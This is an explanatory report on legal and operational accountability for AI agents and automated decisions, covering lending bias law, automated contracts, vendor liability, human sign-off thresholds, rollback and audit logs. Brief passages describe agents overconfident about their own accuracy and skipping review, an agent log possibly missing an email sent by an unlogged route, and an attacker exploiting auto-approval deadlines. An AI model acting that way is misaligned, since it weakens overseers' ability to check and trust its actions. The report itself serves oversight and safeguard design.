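A lender can disadvantage a group without considering who belongs to it. Suppose a model uses the average default rate among former students of the applicant's university. Race is not one of its inputs, but it approves 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. American lawyers call this disparate impact. Where the law recognises it, the lender has to show that the factor serves a legitimate business need. The lender can still lose if another factor would predict defaults about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

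Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", from 1977 until 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, an advocacy group that opposes the test's removal. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the test in a final rule on 22 April 2026 and now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July.

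It is still illegal for lenders to refuse someone because of race. Researchers have tested whether changing only the name on an application causes a model to reject it. If it did, the lender could face a claim. The new rule mainly protects lenders whose models produce unequal results from neutral-looking data.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's revised ECOA rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* reports that fair-lending groups and two other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. The parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from a group that represents them.

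The challengers argue that the statute permits disparate-impact claims, so the CFPB had no power to remove them. They also allege that the agency did not properly consider public comments or how long people had relied on the old rule, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). The agency replies that the statute's text does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Perera (2026) reports in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that the agency has urged the Washington judge to uphold the rule and dismissed much of the challenge as disagreement about policy.

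Someone refused credit today might get nothing even if the challengers win. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* argues that a revived effects test would therefore mostly apply to future conduct, but concedes that the meaning of "good faith" is uncertain in this context. A lender that knew its model produced a large gap and chose not to investigate might have a weaker defence than one that had looked for an alternative.

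Other laws still apply to some of these cases. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. Her office alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's university, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested for such effects. The settlement ended the case without a court ruling on the allegations.

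### When an automated order binds a company

In supply chains, the usual legal question is whether a company must honor an order that its agent should not have placed. Under American law, it must by default. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two computer programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the terms. Under the Act's official commentary, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

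Suppose a factory's agent needs 600 motors at $30 each but orders 6,000, and the supplier accepts. The factory now has a contract for $180,000 instead of $18,000. An internal instruction to spend no more than $20,000 would probably not get the factory out of the contract, because the supplier had no way to know about it. A spending limit enforced by the ordering software would have blocked the order.

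The factory may still be able to cancel the order if the mistake was obvious. Under general American contract law, a company can cancel a contract because of its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it and the company did not bear the risk of that mistake. If the factory had ordered between 500 and 700 motors every month for years, the supplier should probably have questioned an order for 6,000. If the agent ordered 900 because it had misread a stock figure, the supplier would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

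The 1999 Act gives more help to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. If a buyer types 100 instead of 10 and the seller's website offers no chance to correct it, she can cancel if she reports the error promptly and returns what she received. There is no similar rule for a company whose own agent makes the mistake.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the party that uses the system for that purpose. An action is generally still attributed to the user even if the outcome was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A model law has no legal force until a country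 enacts it.

### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's highest court considered a plainly mistaken trade between computer programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine stopped its software from placing the usual orders, which left almost no orders on the market. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether with bitcoin at the best price available.

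B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set this as a fallback price for when the program lacked market data. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The result depended on what B2C2 knew, because under Singapore's law of mistake it matters whether one side knew of the other's error. A program cannot know anything, so the majority considered what its programmer had known or believed, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not foreseen this error or set the price to exploit it. The majority therefore held that the contracts stood and that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades.

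Lord Mance, one of the judges, disagreed. He would have set the trades aside because a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The two approaches could produce different results for the 6,000 motors if the supplier also used an automated system. The majority's approach would require the factory to show that the supplier's programmer knew such mistakes were likely. Lord Mance's would require only that any sensible salesperson who saw the order would have queried it. His approach is closer to UNCITRAL's rule and gives suppliers a reason to have unusual orders checked.

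The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so the programmer's intentions were a reasonable guide to its behaviour, but nobody writes down in advance what a language-model agent will offer in each situation. A court might instead consider what the company that installed the agent knew about how it tends to behave, but that could reward companies for not testing it.

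### Who pays when security software shuts down the wrong computer

A company that suffers a wrongful shutdown usually has a contract with the vendor, but it may recover little under it. The Microsoft Customer Agreement, the standard terms for business customers, limits Microsoft's liability for a subscription to what the customer paid for it in the 12 months before the incident. It also excludes liability for lost profits and business interruption.

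In the earlier example, wrongly isolating a warehouse server cost £20,000. If the company had paid £6,000 for the software that year, it could recover no more than £6,000. Since most of the £20,000 came from interrupted work, the company might recover nothing. An employee who loses a day's work because of a lockout has no contract with the vendor.

Vendors have reason to set these limits because a single faulty rule can affect many customers at once, as in the DigiCert case. A vendor that had to pay for every interruption would charge much more or make its software slower to act. Customers also choose some of the settings, such as which servers to exclude. But the limits mean the vendor bears little of the cost of its false positives, so its main financial reason to avoid them is the risk of losing customers.

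A dispute between CrowdStrike and Delta Air Lines is testing how far a contract can limit a vendor's liability. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta claimed losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a serious form of carelessness that contractual limits often do not cover. An AI agent that isolated a customer's whole network could lead to a similar dispute, although no agent decided to shut down the computers in this case.

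### The defence that the AI acted on its own

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund. The tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay the customer about C$812. A company might similarly argue that it is not responsible for a decision its AI made by itself.

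Under California's AB 316, a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or shares the fault with someone else.

AB 316 also does not determine how to divide a loss between the company that built an agent and the one that used it. Either company can still blame the other, but not the agent.

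### Should the user or the developer answer?

The case for holding the deploying firm responsible is that it chose to use the agent, profits from it and decides how much freedom it has. The person harmed can also identify that firm easily. A refused applicant knows her lender, but she may never learn which company built the model that misread her payslip. Singapore's IMDA also holds the deploying firm accountable.

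Developers may be better able to prevent some errors than the firms that use their software. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 200 lenders use the same faulty software to read payslips. The developer could fix the fault for £50,000, while adding a separate check at each lender would cost £5,000, or £1 million in total. But only a lender can change its own cut-off score, and the developer cannot foresee every use of a general language model.

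The two views are compatible if the deploying firm compensates the person harmed and then recovers the money from the developer. But contracts like Microsoft's may prevent that recovery. A small lender has little power to negotiate better terms, so it could have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor fix.

The EU is making it easier to sue developers, but only for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person claiming compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data must prove that the software was defective, but not that the developer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a borrower who was refused a loan or a factory whose agent ordered too many motors.

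### Named officers and nominal approvers

A company can treat compensation as a cost of doing business, so some people also want a named individual to answer for each system. Senior managers at British banks are already subject to such a regime. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, regulators can penalise her personally, but only if they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers have a strong reason to ask how often an agent makes mistakes if they could lose their careers over them.

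The danger is that the person the company names as responsible has little control over the agent's decisions. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she had some control over the outcome. They also criticised Uber's safety culture, which she had no power to change.

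The analyst in the earlier example, who has only a minute to approve each security action, has much less control. If she approves the shutdown of the wrong server, her signature makes it easy to blame her, even though her employer set the caseload. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often cannot do the oversight that such policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies can give false reassurance and let institutions shift responsibility away from themselves.

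Supporters of individual responsibility can reply that this is an argument for naming someone more senior. The executive who chose to buy the system, set the caseload and decided what the system may do without approval controls the error rate far more than the analyst does. She can answer for those choices without examining each decision. The EU AI Act follows similar reasoning in requiring the lender to ensure that human overseers have the competence, training and authority to do the job.

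That reply works only if the executive really has those powers. If the board fixed the budget and the vendor can change the model overnight, she may be in charge in name only, like the analyst. Her responsibility can also be separated from the company's. A regulator may take years to investigate whether she took reasonable steps, but the company can restore the server, reopen the loan application or pay for the surplus motors straight away.

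## Limiting, catching and undoing wrong decisions

The law mostly determines who has to explain or pay after an agent makes a wrong decision. The company that runs the agent also has to choose beforehand which decisions need human sign-off. Comparing expected costs can help with that choice, and other safeguards can limit the damage from decisions the agent makes alone.

### When to ask a person

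If an agent's action has probability *p* of being right, and a wrong action causes a loss of *W*, the expected loss from acting without review is (1 − *p*)*W*.

Asking a person first costs *r* for the reviewer's time. It also delays the act, which causes a loss of *D* if the act was right. The reviewer catches a share *c* of wrong acts, and the rest go ahead anyway. The expected cost of asking is therefore:

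*r* + *pD* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)*W*

Acting without review is cheaper when:

*pD* + *r* > *c*(1 − *p*)*W*

The left side is the cost of review, and the right side is the loss that review prevents. The table applies the rule to invented figures, and the first two rows treat the reviewer's time as negligible.

| Decision | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $45,000 | At most $200 | Act |
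| Isolate a production server | $45,000 | $80,000 | Ask |
| Refuse a loan, counting the lender's loss | $49.70 | $27 | Act |
| Refuse a loan, counting the applicant's loss too | $49.70 | $72 | Ask |

In the two security cases, the agent is 90% likely to be right that an intruder controls the machine, and if it is right, waiting for a reviewer would cost $50,000. Wrongly isolating the laptop costs only $2,000, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth the delay. Wrongly isolating the server costs $1 million, so a reviewer who catches 80% of such mistakes is worth waiting for unless her time costs more than $35,000.

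In the loan case, 97% of refusals are right, delay costs $10, review costs $40, and the reviewer catches 30% of wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal costs the lender $3,000, the lender saves money by automating. Suppose the applicant also loses $5,000 because she has to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere. Counting her loss makes human review less expensive overall than automating, but that loss never appears in the lender's accounts.

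The rule can also favour automation simply because the review is poor. When the applicant's loss is included, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least about 21% of wrong refusals. A lender whose reviewers fall below that level should try to improve the review before abolishing it. The rule also doesn't account for reviewers who block correct actions, as some did in the field studies.

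### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. In the last row of the table, an overconfident agent that put its chance of being right at 99% instead of 97% would value the review at $24 and wrongly skip it.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on a simpler version of the rule, in which delay causes no loss and the reviewer catches every error. An agent should then act alone when *p* exceeds 1 − *r*/*W*. The models predicted outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and test condition.

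A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular sets of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan cases and 27 points too high in one set of online comments.

GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 64.7% of the time, and 87.1% when the researchers told it the relative costs and let it reason for longer. A small Qwen model trained to work through the calculation got almost every case right when given the prediction's likely accuracy, *p*, and about 84% right without it. A company could therefore leave the calculation to ordinary software and estimate *p* from past decisions that people have checked. The loan test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the lender's past decision, so it could not detect the lender's own mistakes.

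The rule also treats each decision separately, so 1,000 wrongly isolated laptops count as 1,000 times the cost of one, or $2 million. If a faulty update isolated them all on the same morning, the company might have to stop work entirely and lose far more.

It also doesn't account for who bears the errors. Suppose 10% of refused applicants have two jobs, and 12% of their refusals are wrong, compared with only 2% of the others. Overall, 3% of refusals are still wrong, so a lender that counted only its own $3,000 loss would automate every refusal. But for applicants with two jobs, review would prevent an average loss of $108 per file and cost $48.80. The lender should send those files to a person, but it first has to discover the pattern.

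### Before the agent acts

Hard limits work best for orders and payments, where a larger amount usually means a larger possible loss. Spending limits reduced the worst losses in the simulated beer supply chain. But a maximum loan size doesn't protect applicants whom the system wrongly refuses.

Limiting what an agent can decide alone can protect loan applicants from wrong refusals. A lender could let its system approve small loans but require an underwriter to sign off on every refusal. Similarly, a security team can exclude a payroll account from automatic lockouts.

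In a trial run, the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. This suits lending, because an underwriter can decide the same applications and the lender can examine every disagreement. A trial is less informative for stock orders, because the next week's stock reflects the planner's order. If the agent would have ordered 900 motors and the planner ordered 600, the trial cannot show how the agent would have handled its own surplus. This matters because in the simulations the agents' orders became more erratic as the weeks passed. In security, a short trial can reveal false positives but may not include any real attacks.

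### While the agent is working

*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives an example of escalation in purchasing. An agent prepares a $45,000 order, which exceeds its $10,000 limit and is classed as irreversible under its rules. The agent suspends the order and sends it to the supply chain manager, then submits it once the manager approves. Checking reversibility as well as price is useful, because a $9,000 order for custom-made parts can be just as hard to cancel.

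*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that compete for a person's limited attention. An agent can keep searching while it waits for an answer and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. In the missed payslip case, it could ask an underwriter why the reported income and the bank deposits differ, then find the second employer itself.

Escalation can fail if nobody replies. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn about systems that approve requests automatically after a deadline. An attacker could submit a request on a Friday with a two-hour deadline, and the system would act before anyone returned on Monday. Unanswered payment requests should therefore expire. For a suspicious login, it may be safer to restrict access until an analyst reviews it.

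The approval screen can also mislead the reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a button labelled "Update customer record" that directly changes a live database. They compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI and expert review, so it covers possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

A rate limit restricts how many times an agent can act in a given period. If a security agent may lock only 20 accounts an hour and a faulty update flags 3,000 employees, only 20 of them lose access in the first hour. The same limit would slow the defence against an intruder with 200 stolen passwords, so an analyst should be alerted when the agent reaches the limit and be able to raise it. A lender could pause automatic refusals if the share of applications it refuses suddenly doubled.

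A stop control lets a person halt the agent altogether. It has to reach every running copy, which OpenAI found difficult after the Hugging Face intrusion. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. If the factory's agent has cancelled a delayed shipment of motors but not yet ordered replacements, stopping it leaves the factory with no motors on order. Whoever stops the agent therefore needs a list of its unfinished steps.

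### Finding and repairing mistakes afterwards

Rereading a sample of decisions can reveal mistakes that nobody complains about. If 3% of a lender's refusals are wrong, a random sample of 100 refusals has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. But if the reviewer recognises only 30% of wrong refusals, her chance of finding one falls to about 60%. When she finds one, the lender can search for other decisions with the same fault.

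How far a company can reverse a mistake depends on what the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an act exactly:

- Someone has recorded the complete earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the act can restore that state without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A mistaken lockout can usually meet all three. A lender can reopen a refused application, but the applicant may already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. Once a signed order has reached the supplier, the factory may need the supplier's agreement to cancel it. If the supplier refuses, the factory can only reduce the loss, perhaps by reselling the motors or using them over the following months. If the company cannot restore what someone lost, it can pay compensation.

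Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then simulated a later change by someone else. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change. Merging the versions preserved it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, a warehouse that restored yesterday's stock record could lose the record of this morning's deliveries.

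Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 software tools that agents can use. They put 203 outside the safest class, including 115 in the class that is hardest to reverse. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 matched the reviewed ratings.

### A system that undoes its own repairs

Few agents can reverse what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing effects outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment, was even rarer.

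One system that researchers have tested is STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services without human intervention. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divide the work among agents that detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The system measures the severity of a fault as:

severity = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts.

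Before a repair, STRATUS records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state.

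Undo works only if every command is reversible, so STRATUS blocks destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup drive instead of deleting it. Where possible, it tests commands without applying them. It also allows only one agent at a time to change the system.

On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues say that undoing failed attempts and trying again was key to solving complex problems. But the 1.5 figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much undo contributed.

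The guarantee is only that severity won't end up higher than it started. Customers may still notice the temporary rise from 12 to 18, because the repair takes place on the live service. A change that corrupts data without triggering an alert could also pass the severity check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a system interacts with the outside world. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can audit this kind of rollback only after the agent has acted, and proposes working out the recovery steps first so that a person can inspect them before approving the action.

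### When the confirmation goes missing

An agent cannot repair a mistake correctly if it does not know whether its action took effect. Suppose the factory's agent orders 600 motors for £18,000 and the supplier accepts, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent places the order again, the factory buys 1,200 motors for £36,000, and the £20,000 limit on each order would not prevent this because each order is below it.

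*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation by running tasks such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money, both normally and with the confirmation missing. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete normally. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

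The best protection was an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. It raised success from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. But the receiving system has to support these keys, and it did in only three of the 12 tasks. Across all the tasks, the improvement of 10.7 percentage points could have been due to chance.

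The main study used two small models, though Sah and colleagues also found a gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models. A larger model would have the same difficulty if it could not ask the supplier whether the order had arrived. A purchasing system should therefore give every order a unique number and check that number with the supplier before retrying the order.

### Reconstructing a decision from separate logs

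To correct a decision, a company has to find out how the agent reached it. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with a mortgage application that passes through four agents, each with its own database. The credit agent records a credit score of 738 and a preliminary debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) of 32%. The income agent verifies an income of $118,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 35.3%. A third agent values the property at $398,000, and a fourth approves the loan with conditions.

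An investigator can match the four records by application number but cannot tell why the ratio rose. If the applicant's debts stayed the same, the preliminary ratio implied an income of about $130,000. She may have overstated her income, or the income agent may have missed one of her jobs. The investigator also cannot tell whether the final agent used the 35.3% ratio, the outdated 32% ratio or neither.

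A joined record would need to connect the steps as well as store their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an identifier for the whole task and another for each step, with a link to the step that requested it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the authority for each action, the data or systems it affected, the policy that applied and the outcome. For the mortgage, the record should also include:

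- The exact figures each agent received, and which earlier figures they replaced.
- The time of each step, from synchronised clocks.
- The version of each model and lending rule in use.
- Any exception that a person approved.

Standard software may not keep good enough records to explain an agent's decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that, in one regulated financial deployment, no agent framework by itself produced a record good enough to explain a credit refusal. The developers had to record the messages between agents, because each model's output alone did not show how the agents had combined their findings.

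A record can also be authentic but incomplete. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a digitally signed log passes its integrity check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Companies can look for such gaps by comparing the agent's log with records the agent does not control, such as a bank statement or a supplier's order book.

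*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for joining the records to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

Even a complete record may not show whether a figure affected a language model's decision, since the model can receive the 35.3% ratio without using it. The lender could rerun the final step many times with 32% and many times with 35.3%, keeping everything else the same, and compare how often the agent approves the loan. If the approval rates are about equal, the change in the ratio probably didn't affect the decision.
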